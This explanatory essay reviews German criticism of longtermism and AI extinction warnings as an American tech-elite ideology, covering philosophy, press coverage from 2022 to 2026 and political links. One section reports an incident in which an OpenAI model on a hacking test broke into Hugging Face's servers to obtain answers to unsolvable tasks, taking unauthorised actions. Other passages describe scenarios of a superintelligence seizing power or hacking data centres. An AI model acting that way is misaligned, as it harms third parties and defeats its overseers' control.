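# German criticism of longtermism and AI extinction risk as a Silicon Valley ideology

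## What is longtermism, and what do German critics mean by calling it a Silicon Valley ideology?

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad explain in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) that "far" means thousands or even millions of years ahead. Since 2022, many German journalists, academics and digital-rights groups have called this view, and warnings that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, the ideology of a rich American technology elite. By "ideology" they mean roughly that these ideas suit the people who hold them, because they can worry about a hypothetical machine and the next million years while poverty, climate change and the harm that AI does today look small.

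### From famine relief to superintelligence

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. The movement goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in a 1972 essay that distance makes no moral difference. If we have a duty to save a child drowning in a pond in front of us, he reasoned, we also have a duty to help a child starving on another continent. In 2009 the movement's first organisation, Giving What We Can, began looking for the charities that save the most lives for the money. Mosquito nets do very well by this test. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that they save one life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

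Longtermists extended Singer's point to time. They reasoned that if it does not matter where a person lives, it does not matter when, and that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, at 10^13 (a one followed by 13 zeros). He supposed that ten billion people could live around each, which gives 10^23 people. The number would be far higher if computers could run human minds. Bostrom divided the computing power he thought one star could supply, 10^42 operations a second, by the 10^17 needed for a brain, and multiplied the result by the number of stars. He estimated that each century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose 10^38 potential lives.

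Bostrom concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety before speed in developing technology. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such a risk threatens the whole future, whereas a delay wastes a few years out of billions. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

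Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form of longtermism, arguing that effects on the far future outweigh everything else in the most important decisions people face today.

Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, became a central worry partly because every longtermist faces the problem that an action's effects may fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for turning points after which the world stays in a good or bad state for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans would be unlikely to evolve again. Rule by a superintelligence is another. Such a system might seize power to secure its own aims, or a dictator might use it to crush all opposition and then hand it control permanently. Its rule could last because software does not age.

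Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the reasoning with AI. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. The money would then lower the risk by one in 100,000. Their main estimate of the number of future people, averaged over possible futures weighted by probability, is 10^24. On that estimate, every $100 spent does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most cautious estimate, 10^14, it does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025. But the assumed risk and the assumed effect of the spending are both judgements, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety work achieves for its cost.

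### The charge in its German form

Two appeals brought the worry into the news in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence, called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. The Decoder, a technology news site, named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch refused to back the letter. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside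 pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published it with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

On 30 April 2023, between the two appeals, the German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org published *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview that contains nearly every element of the German criticism. Esther Menhard spoke with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who was then writing a doctorate in Hanover. Torres knew these circles from experience, having written for the Future of Life Institute and worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

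Torres saw two dangers in longtermism. The first is that it makes present suffering look trivial. Torres pointed to a passage in which Bostrom describes the Second World War, AIDS and the 1918 flu as "mere ripples" on the great sea of life. In Torres's reading, longtermist writers think climate change will probably kill tens of millions of people but consider this a minor setback on a cosmic scale.

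Torres is right about the ranking. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the good we can do today is small in absolute terms, but they hold that we can do many times more for the far future, and they say openly that many of society's priorities would change if it adopted their view. It is less clear how far longtermists act on this. One commenter on *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord suggests spending about 0.1 percent of GDP on existential risk. The same commenter estimated that even the most longtermist members of the movement would typically leave a fifth of its resources to nearer problems. Another replied that a fair minority of longtermists do believe their causes are astronomically more effective.

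The other danger is violence. Someone who believes utopia is within reach may decide that killing five people, or ten million, is justified if they stand in the way. Earlier utopian movements reasoned like this, and Torres finds the same elements at the core of longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill address the point in a footnote, using the guillotine of the French Revolution as their example. They reply that the ban on atrocities is absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good.

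That is a decent answer about what the theory permits, but a weaker one to Torres, who was talking about what a convinced person might do. Still, Torres named no longtermist who had done anything of the kind. Longtermists disagree about this. One commenter on the forum essay held that atrocities almost never deliver the promised benefits, whether over the next two years or the next million. Another thought that unlimited stakes make a firm line harder to defend.

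The interview also links longtermism to money and power. Torres quoted Musk, who has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, and Menhard noted that Musk had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. The article's introduction names the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn as another adherent, but he is not discussed in the interview. Torres also claimed that much of the research at OpenAI and DeepMind is driven by a longtermist vision in which superintelligence will take humanity into space. Torres cited no document or witness for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's advice to put safety before speed. Torres's explanation is that longtermists expect superintelligence to bring either annihilation or utopia, and that some of them think only they are clever enough to bring about utopia.

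In the same year, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the name TESCREAL for the wider milieu. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which the two treat as one bundle, according to the *TESCREAL* page of Gebru's institute, DAIR. They trace the drive to build human-level AI back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, and they accuse the people behind it of using the language of safety to evade accountability. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything.

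### Torres's arithmetic

Torres used a calculation to show Menhard why the argument appeals to people. If 10^58 people could live in the future, a figure from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, then someone who affects 0.0001 percent of them, or one in a million, affects 10^58 × 10^-6 = 10^52 people. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today, so anyone who decides by the numbers will focus on helping future people.

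As Torres put it, the sum contains no probability; the benefactor simply succeeds. Adding one hardly helps the poor. If the chance of success were one in 10^42, the expected number of people affected would still be ten billion. What does make a difference is the size of the future, as the estimates of Greaves and MacAskill show when they take the place of 10^58:

| Future people | One in a million of them | Compared with 1.3 billion |
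| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^58 (Torres, after Bostrom) | 10^52 | about 8 × 10^42 times as many |
| 10^24 (Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate) | 10^18 | about 770 million times as many |
| 10^18 (their low estimate) | 10^12 | about 770 times as many |
| 10^14 (their restricted estimate) | 10^8 | about one thirteenth as many |

On the restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, today's poor are the larger group. This does not refute Greaves and MacAskill, who compare what $100 can buy rather than the sizes of two groups. But the enormous margin in Torres's example comes from the most speculative estimate available.

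It also needs some moral assumptions, including that future people count as much as present ones. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state this as a premise in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, writing that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Most moral philosophers agree, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount on later welfare would defeat their argument. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* departs from the premise and proposes giving the near and the far future roughly equal weight overall, so that no number of future people can far outweigh the present.

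The argument also assumes that value adds up across people, so that each new happy life counts as a gain. Many reject this. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything by never coming into existence. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on such a view, if no one now alive will live to see space settled, extinction is bad because it would take some 40 years from each living person. That makes it a very important concern, comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that dominates all others. Greaves and MacAskill think that the case of superintelligence avoids the objection, because a ruling AI would decide how well a huge population lives, and that matters even to people who see no value in creating the population.

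The argument also takes tiny probabilities at face value. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand people for sure and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected payoff, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They call this worry "fanaticism" and list it among the weakest points of their case. They tentatively stand by expected-value reasoning, partly because the known alternatives also have strange consequences, and partly because they think society's chances of making a difference are not that small. For $1 billion, the chance is one in 100,000, which is larger than the one-in-a-million risks that people sensibly guard against with helmets and seat belts. For a single donor with $10,000, the chance may be more like one in ten billion, and they are less sure the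 reasoning holds in that case.

Another problem is whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead. Longtermists have worked on this themselves, including Tarsney in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) also concede in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a modest version of the view, in which a few risks matter a great deal in a few decisions. Critics mostly fear a much more sweeping version, which some longtermists do hold.

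### Four claims in one charge

Critics use the word "ideology" to make several accusations, which need different evidence. Some concern the ideas' origins in Oxford philosophy, effective altruism and the fortunes of people like Musk. Biographies and funding records can settle most of these.

In his 2023 essay *KI wird uns alle umbringen!* ("AI will kill us all!"), Julian Müller, a doctoral student of theology in Tübingen, makes a harsher accusation about whom longtermism serves. He borrows a question that Christian Stöcker asked in *Der Spiegel* in November 2021, whether longtermism's very rich backers like it mainly because it excuses them from dealing with present suffering and their own part in it. The question is fair, but neither writer offers much evidence about the backers' motives.

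Müller and Torres also say that the ideas distract from other problems, above all climate change. To judge this claim, one would need to know where attention, money and legislation have gone.

Finally, the warnings may be false. Müller touches on this when he says that AI risk lacks the broad scientific certainty behind climate research. This is the only one of the four claims that is about AI itself. The other three, that the warnings come from Oxford, flatter billionaires and crowd out better causes, can all be true even if the danger is real. A suspicious origin is a reason to check a warning more carefully.

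The warning about AI extinction also does not depend on longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey published in 2018 in which 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the existential risk from human-level AI. If a catastrophe of that kind killed everyone, a 5 percent chance would mean 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. The estimate may be badly wrong, but showing that would require evidence about AI.

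## How have German newspapers and news sites covered AI extinction warnings since 2022?

Critics in German-language media have repeatedly asked who is issuing AI extinction warnings and what they gain from them. In 2023 they pointed to the philosophy of longtermism, in 2025 to the politics of Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, and in autumn 2026 to the sales interests of AI companies. Other journalists have treated the danger as real, including after July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's servers. Individual articles can illustrate these arguments, but they can't establish what share of the German press makes them.

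### A bestseller and a bankruptcy

In summer 2022 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism aimed at general readers. Most of the media attention was friendly. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, mentions a profile in the *New Yorker*, a review featured on the cover of *Time* and an endorsement from Musk. Siedler published a German translation and promoted it on *Neue Technologien, Umgang mit Krisen, Werte*, a page that the Berlin weekly *der Freitag* ran in cooperation with the publisher. One comment on the page praises the book as a rousing appeal to make long-term thinking our top moral priority. The page was advertising, so it doesn't show what German reviewers thought.

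In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a year later a New York jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had followed the effective altruist idea of "earning to give", making as much money as possible in order to donate it. Torres writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that MacAskill became Bankman-Fried's moral adviser after a lunch in 2012.

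FTX's collapse gave critics a scandal to support their earlier suspicion, and they were still citing it years later. *The grand plan*, published by the technology news site heise online after Donald Trump's return to office in 2025, presents Bankman-Fried as the prominent example of earning to give and argues that the principle overrides traditional ethics. One fraud cannot establish that, because other people follow the principle by taking a well-paid job and donating part of their salary. The German criticism also began before the collapse. Stöcker had asked about longtermism's rich backers in *Der Spiegel* a year earlier.

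### Spring 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 prompted another round of coverage. On 6 April the left-wing Zurich weekly *WOZ* published *Leiden am und für den Algorithmus* ("Suffering from and for the algorithm"), about Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the tech industry's own warnings. According to the summary under the headline, anyone who looks at Silicon Valley's fears soon finds some rather dubious ones. Torres gave the interview to netzpolitik.org later that month. In the same year Müller explained the "intellectual background" of the excitement in the online theological magazine feinschwarz.net.

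Torres and Müller both attributed the warnings to the beliefs of the people behind them, and so did critics elsewhere. The Taipei Times (2023) reported on 29 August that longtermism had helped to frame the AI debate around extinction, and that critics thought this drew attention away from data theft and biased algorithms. It also quoted Torres, as heise online did later. Torres is the main source for three of these articles, so they are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, even though Torres is a former insider.

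### Musk, Thiel and Trump

Trump's second inauguration, in January 2025, gave the criticism a political target. heise online saw the ideology in Musk's companies. It wrote that SpaceX aims to spread humanity across several planets, Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers, and Musk's AI work follows the logic of longtermism. Torres said that greed and the desire for power explain only part of Musk's alliance with Trump. Torres also saw a deeper purpose, but cited thin evidence for it, a short speech after the inauguration in which Musk thanked supporters for making the future of civilisation secure.

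The article also gets some history wrong. It credits transhumanists such as Bostrom with developing effective altruism, which MacAskill and Toby Ord founded. It counts Thiel among the rich men the movement attracted, but the only view of his it reports, that freedom and democracy are no longer compatible, is not an effective altruist idea. On other points heise online is more careful, noting that many effective altruists work on global health and poverty and that not everyone shares its critical assessment.

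Coverage still paired Musk and Thiel in May 2026, when *Tech billionaires and power* (2026), a video by Kirschey and Hauer for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reported critics' warnings that extreme ideologies may drive the two men's growing power. In September, Christopher Coenen made a stronger charge in *It's the Oligarchy, Stupid!* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog, a German site about constitutional law. He considers a debate limited to data protection, discrimination and the quality of algorithms too narrow, and sees the most urgent problem as algorithmic power serving a new tech oligarchy's anti-democratic project of world domination.

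But the people whom critics group together have fallen out. Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026), an opinion piece in a London student newspaper, reports that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of Trump captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Critics who attribute a single ideology to both Trump's allies and the people warning of extinction have to explain that hostility.

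### A break-in, a resignation and a call to slow down

By then critics had an actual event to deal with. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which supplies machine-learning developers, announced a break-in. A week later OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

Reinboth's *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt* ("The AI bosses' strange warnings, clearly explained"), in the member-funded magazine *Krautreporter*, described how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. Some of the tasks were unsolvable. The model found out that the answers were on Hugging Face's servers and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI, it did several things the researchers had never authorised.

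In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Weltuntergang mit Werbewirkung* ("Doomsday as advertising"; Adami, 2026), an article in the Luxembourg weekly *woxx*, quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards a self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives. Coxon saw "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", according to *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026).

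Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the risk of extinction at more than 10 percent. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) notes that this was a personal estimate for the next decade and that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk.

Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that AI could shut down large parts of the internet or help bioterrorists. He called on the US government to steer AI research. Reinboth notes that Amodei had made similar appeals before, but this time Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

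### The sceptical response

The Berlin daily *taz* published two sceptical pieces on 14 September. According to the standfirst of Lagozinski's *Entschleunigung mit Hintergedanken* (2026) ("Slowing down with ulterior motives"), experts doubt that altruism is behind the companies' wish to slow down. The standfirst of Schmollack's commentary *Kommt mal wieder runter!* (2026) ("Calm down!") attributes the panic to what is probably more a marketing strategy than a real danger, and a caption calls the "slop machines" harmless. Five days later, Drosdowski asked in the standfirst of *Das KI-Kartenhaus* (2026) ("The AI house of cards") whether we should now panic.

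On 3 October, the *taz* columnist Sander called the extinction claim ridiculous and said the real threat was much more immediate, in *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst* (2026) ("Yes, AI will kill us all, but not the way you think"). The headline above the column calls the claim a diversion by Anthropic. The trade magazine *iBusiness* ran Halm's *Die Bullshit-Apokalypse* (2026), whose standfirst compares the AI bosses to card players with nothing in their hand, trying to bluff their way out of their obligations. A week after Sander's column, the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* published Andreas Geldner's *Die KI-Gurus und ihr Gotteskomplex* ("The AI gurus and their God complex"), a subscriber-only article presented in its standfirst as an analysis of a debate that has got out of hand.

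In *Nicht mit einem Knall, mit Geraune* (2026) ("Not with a bang but with murmuring"), published in *WOZ*, Hackbarth asks how anyone calculated the seemingly exact probabilities of 10, 25 or 50 percent. He argues that companies have never cared about the social costs of their business, and that the oil industry did all it could to hide its part in global warming. When AI companies advertise a danger, he therefore suspects a bluff, because nobody can doubt that these tools work if they could end the world. He also admits that outsiders cannot know how powerful the newest systems are, because private companies develop them. He thinks the warnings mainly show that the industry is under no social control.

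His question about the numbers is fair, because Hubinger's figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. But if outsiders cannot know how powerful the systems are, they also cannot know that the companies are bluffing.

Adami argues that language models guess the next word from statistics, much like a phone keyboard, and that an agent is just software that follows the model's instructions. Adami attributes any resemblance between the messages of OpenAI's agents and science fiction to the science fiction in the training data. Adami also recounts the well-known story of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which hacks other data centres for computing power, subjugates people and digs up the planet until only paperclips remain. Adami dismisses this as far from reality because no program has such abilities.

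That is true of the story as a whole. But the story begins with an AI hacking someone else's computers to complete its task, and Adami's own article is about an AI that did this. Describing how a program produces text is not enough to establish what it can do.

In the debate since 2023, "ideology" had been a name for fearing superintelligence, but that autumn it was also used for rushing towards it. ntv's *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026) ("A totalitarian ideology lies behind the dangers of a superintelligence") appeared on 5 October. According to its standfirst, some tech billionaires believe in unconditional progress and a coming superintelligence, whatever the harm to humanity. The slogan above the headline is that anyone who slows AI down commits "murder". This is accelerationism, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible, which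 is the opposite of what Coxon wants.

### Journalists who took the danger seriously

The same news sites also ran articles that treated extinction as an open question. On 16 September, ntv published Kai Stoppel's *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026), which uses a thought experiment to show how a superintelligence could wipe out humanity. According to its standfirst, some insiders consider the risk real within a few years. Two weeks later Stoppel took up the suspicion about motives in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* (2026) ("Why are AI companies, of all people, warning of the apocalypse?"). Its standfirst treats what is behind the warnings and how likely such a disaster is as separate questions. The Swiss news site watson published Huber's *Wie KI die Menschheit auslöschen könnte* (2026), an analysis with six scenarios for how AI could kill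 everyone.

German readers could also read the argument from one of its proponents after the media organisation acTVism (2025) published a German transcript of an American interview with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in October 2025.

Reinboth belongs partly in this group. He says readers don't need to be afraid. Germany's federal cybersecurity office and all the German security experts he talked to say they currently worry less about autonomous attacks than about people without expertise who use AI to exploit known security holes. But Reinboth also quotes Michael Färber of TU Dresden, who thinks superintelligence could be dangerous enough to prepare for now, even if it is 50 or 100 years away. Reinboth himself concedes that an AI with a harmless goal could do great damage, because even experts cannot predict how it will pursue that goal.

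That last point is close to what safety researchers fear. In the paperclip story, too, a human sets the goal.

The journalist Georg Diez took the danger most seriously, in a newsletter essay published three weeks before the September headlines. In *KI und Ideologiekritik* (Diez, 2026) ("AI and the critique of ideology"), he finds it crazy that a few people are, by their own account, gambling with everyone else's survival and getting enormous sums for it. He argues that nobody would let them experiment with anthrax like this. For Diez, the shock of the Hugging Face incident was the sudden realisation that AI may decide for itself what to use its power for, as the "doomsayers" had predicted for years.

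Reinboth disputes that the AI broke free. He argues that it pursued a goal OpenAI had given it and used an ordinary "door" in the test environment. Both accounts are partly right, because OpenAI set the goal but the model selected the break-in as the way to pursue it.

Diez criticises the companies' language and the conditions under which they build AI. He points to the headline of OpenAI's statement, in which OpenAI and Hugging Face respond "jointly" to a security incident, as though the burglar and the victim were partners. He objects even more to how helplessly everyone else accepted it. He looks for political answers about who owns the technology, how it works and which democratic rules apply to it. He criticises the ideas of tech billionaires but does not conclude that the danger is invented.

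### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics differ on how the warnings benefit AI companies. Hackbarth and Adami think that fear advertises a product's power. LaBossiere, an American philosopher, argues that established companies gain protection from competitors, because they can afford to comply with strict rules that keep newcomers out. Critics in Britain and the United States have similar suspicions. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

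There is some evidence for the advertising theory. Adami recalls that in 2019 OpenAI said GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, might be too dangerous to release to the public. It said the same of later models and released them all. Adami adds that Musk signed the call for a pause in 2023 and founded an AI company soon afterwards. The Musk example is stronger because his conduct contradicted the letter he had signed, whereas OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2 were fake news and spam, not extinction. The timing in 2026 may also support the theory. Four days after Schmollack's commentary, Torres wrote that Anthropic's stock-market flotation might be imminent, and a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to look powerful.

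The Hugging Face incident does not fit the theory well. The victim made it public a week before OpenAI explained it, so the claim that the AI was powerful did not rest on OpenAI's word alone. The incident also made OpenAI look careless, and Adami himself accuses the company of ignoring safety rules and leaving the test unsupervised.

Hackbarth's comparison with the oil industry also weakens his own argument. Oil companies hid the danger of their product because they expected the truth to hurt them. If AI companies talk about theirs, a bluff is only one possible explanation. In *Dear AI Companies*, which attacks "doom trolling", Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison makes the AI companies look irresponsible, but not like good advertisers, since few people would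 buy the truck.

Coxon's resignation is even harder to explain as marketing, because Coxon publicly attacked both the company and its main competitor. Money would be an even better test, since a researcher who gives up shares before a flotation makes a financial sacrifice, while one who keeps them may profit from the warning. Reinboth offers a different explanation, comparing Coxon to Blake Lemoine, the Google employee who told the press in 2022 that a chatbot had become conscious and who seems to have believed it. The comparison implies that Coxon is sincere but wrong.

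The companies' appeals for regulation are ambiguous. According to Adami, Altman and Amodei demanded worldwide rules, while ntv reported two weeks earlier that the AI companies reject state regulation. Both can be true if the companies support rules in general but resist particular ones. A general appeal commits a company to little. Backing a binding law that restricts its own models would be a good sign that a company is sincere, while backing one that mainly burdens newcomers would support LaBossiere's suspicion.

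The marketing theory is also hard to reconcile with the older charge of ideology, because AI bosses who truly believe in the danger are not pretending. Torres calls Anthropic basically an effective altruist organisation and Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. If Torres is right, Amodei probably believes what he says about the danger, and Halm is wrong to call it a bluff. Adami can still find both advertising and ideology in the same campaign, because people can profit from a sincere warning.

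Lohner makes the most defensible version of this argument in *KI-Horrorwarnungen sind die ideale Werbung für Techriesen* (2026) ("AI horror warnings are the ideal advertising for tech giants"), published by ntv on 3 October. According to the standfirst, the warnings are likely to pay off regardless of which risk is real. That may well be right, but then the payoff is no evidence about the risk, and Schmollack's conclusion that there is probably little real danger does not follow from it.

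## Is concern about AI extinction the creed of an American tech elite?

Concern about AI extinction is only partly the creed of an American tech elite. Effective altruism has close ties to the AI company Anthropic, and money from technology fortunes funds much of the research on AI risk. But people can worry about being killed by AI without accepting longtermism, and German critics often attribute a single ideology to both those who want to stop AI and those who want to speed it up.

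### The "spirit" of digital capitalism

In December 2024, the social scientist Max Schnetker gave a talk comparing longtermism with Protestantism as the sociologist Max Weber understood it. He spoke in Hamburg at *38C3*, the Chaos Computer Club's congress on technology, society and utopia.

Weber argued in 1905 that Calvinists, who could not know whether God had chosen them for salvation, looked for a sign of it in worldly success. They worked hard, lived modestly and put their profits back into the business, and this ethic became the "spirit" of early capitalism. Schnetker thinks longtermism plays the same role for digital companies by turning their business goals into a higher purpose, a "computer heaven" in the distant future, and by driving individuals to work harder. He also argues that such ethics of individual achievement can turn fascist, which in his view helps explain why Musk and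 Thiel support Trump. *Longermism* (2025), the University of Erfurt's announcement of a repeat lecture, adds that longtermist ideas serve to justify the fight against the left and the trade unions.

The comparison with Weber's Calvinists fits earning to give well, since a trader who makes a fortune, lives modestly and gives the rest to a cause resembles them. It fits the extinction warnings less well, because Weber's Calvinists did not ask anyone to stop them from trading. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the White House to slow their own companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), an article hostile to the movement. Schnetker could answer that the employees gave up little by signing a statement.

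The fascist turn is also easier to find among a few famous backers than among ordinary effective altruists. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left.

Torres also calls the movement a religion. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and finds nothing sinister in that. Weber explained what Calvinism did for its believers, but left open whether they were right about God. Schnetker's argument has the same limit. If programmers like longtermism because it makes their work feel important, that helps explain why it spread among them, but does not show whether it is true.

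### Dark Enlightenment and the new fascism

Other critics connect longtermism directly to the American far right. *Politik der dunklen Aufklärung* ("The politics of the dark enlightenment"), an essay by Nosthoff and Maschewski (2025) in the journal *Mittelweg 36*, starts from the technology industry's increasingly apocalyptic talk about its own products. It relates this talk to the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement around the philosopher Nick Land and the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who want to replace democracy with a state run like a company. In 2012 Yarvin proposed a programme called RAGE ("Retire All Government Employees"). Nosthoff and Maschewski see a resemblance to it in the mass dismissals by DOGE, which Musk led under Trump until May 2025.

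They argue that longtermism supplies the moral reason for abandoning democracy, because elections and regulators look like obstacles if humanity's survival is at stake. They quote a post from October 2024 in which Musk wrote that humanity would never reach Mars unless Trump won and got rid of "smothering regulations", and added, "This is existential." They consider longtermism part of Trump's governing agenda.

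Rainer Mühlhoff, a professor of AI ethics in Osnabrück, has written a prize-winning book on AI and the new fascism. His speaker profile for the 2026 re:publica conference, *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*, describes his subject as the link between AI and power, including new forms of exploitation and authoritarian politics. It also raises the question of how to keep apocalyptic scenarios and hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans, from distracting us from present harm. In *Cybernetic Authoritarianism*, a lecture in Hamburg, Nosthoff (2026) spoke of Silicon Valley's "technofascism". In *Glaube an Technik, die Besiedlung des Mars und Longtermism als regressive Krisenbearbeitung*, Ostermayer (2025) worries that Musk and Thiel could turn people against climate policy.

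The case against Musk is good. He funded longtermist institutes, promoted their books and then used the language of existential risk to campaign for Trump. The case against Bostrom is much weaker. Nosthoff and Maschewski write that he wants to accelerate technology and see a parallel with Land, but they also quote his maxim "Minimize existential risk!", from the essay in which he puts safety before speed. They also write that Ord sees no danger to humanity as a whole from climate change, even in the worst case. But according to Brennan, Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks that is high enough for a longtermist to seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

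They have a better argument when they cite Bostrom's idea of a worldwide "high-tech panopticon", in which AI would watch everyone to prevent catastrophes. They acknowledge that Bostrom recognises the risk of totalitarianism. But even sincere fear of extinction can be used to justify giving somebody enormous power. Longtermists worry about this too. One of the scenarios Greaves and MacAskill want to prevent is a dictator using AI to crush all opposition.

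Nosthoff and Maschewski also claim that Musk, Bostrom, Altman and others voiced their fear of extinction less to get AI regulated than to create a myth about its almost magical powers. They cite an academic article that compares the industry to stage magicians. The comparison is an interpretation of how the warnings work and can't establish what the three men intended.

### AlgorithmWatch's three objections

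AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin organisation that refused to back the pause letter, has made the most careful version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, and they agree that future people matter, but they object to how longtermists reason from that premise.

Their first objection is to technological determinism. When people treat superintelligence as inevitable, a guess about the future becomes a fixed assumption behind every other decision. The public then debates how to align the coming machine with human values, when it should be asking which AI it wants and who should build it. Altman, who declared that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, is a good example of this determinism. Loi and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the best-known people warning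 of extinction, as a pessimistic determinist. He is an odd example, because the article they cite argues that we need to shut AI development down, and there would be little point in demanding that if superintelligence were inevitable.

The second is false precision. In longtermists' calculations, even a 1 percent chance of extinction can outweigh human rights. But that 1 percent is an expert's opinion about something that has never happened, so no one can check it through repeated trials, as they could the odds of a coin toss.

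They are right about that, but leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. Loi and colleagues describe another route to the collapse of civilisation, in which human rights violations erode democracy until states can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They call it about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is also a probability judgement. They suspect that longtermists neglect such complicated chains of events, and they concede that showing this would take empirical research.

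Finally, they argue that the calculation looks neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction, but that it isn't. Lives are easier to add up than dignity, so the arithmetic favours utilitarians over people who think that no benefit elsewhere can outweigh a violation of basic rights. This is a serious objection to strong longtermism but a weak one to fearing extinction, since an AI that killed everyone would violate everyone's right to life.

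Loi and colleagues add that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. That may hold for the strong theory. But Brennan replies that, in practice, big effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between charities for people alive today and charities for future generations.

### Money and influence

To show that these ideas have power, Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed Max Katz in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with a member of the European Parliament who goes on to chair the committee writing the EU's AI law.

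This is good evidence of access, but they offer no evidence on whether Katz changed anything Heinrich did. They also don't compare the $336 million with what technology companies spend on lobbying.

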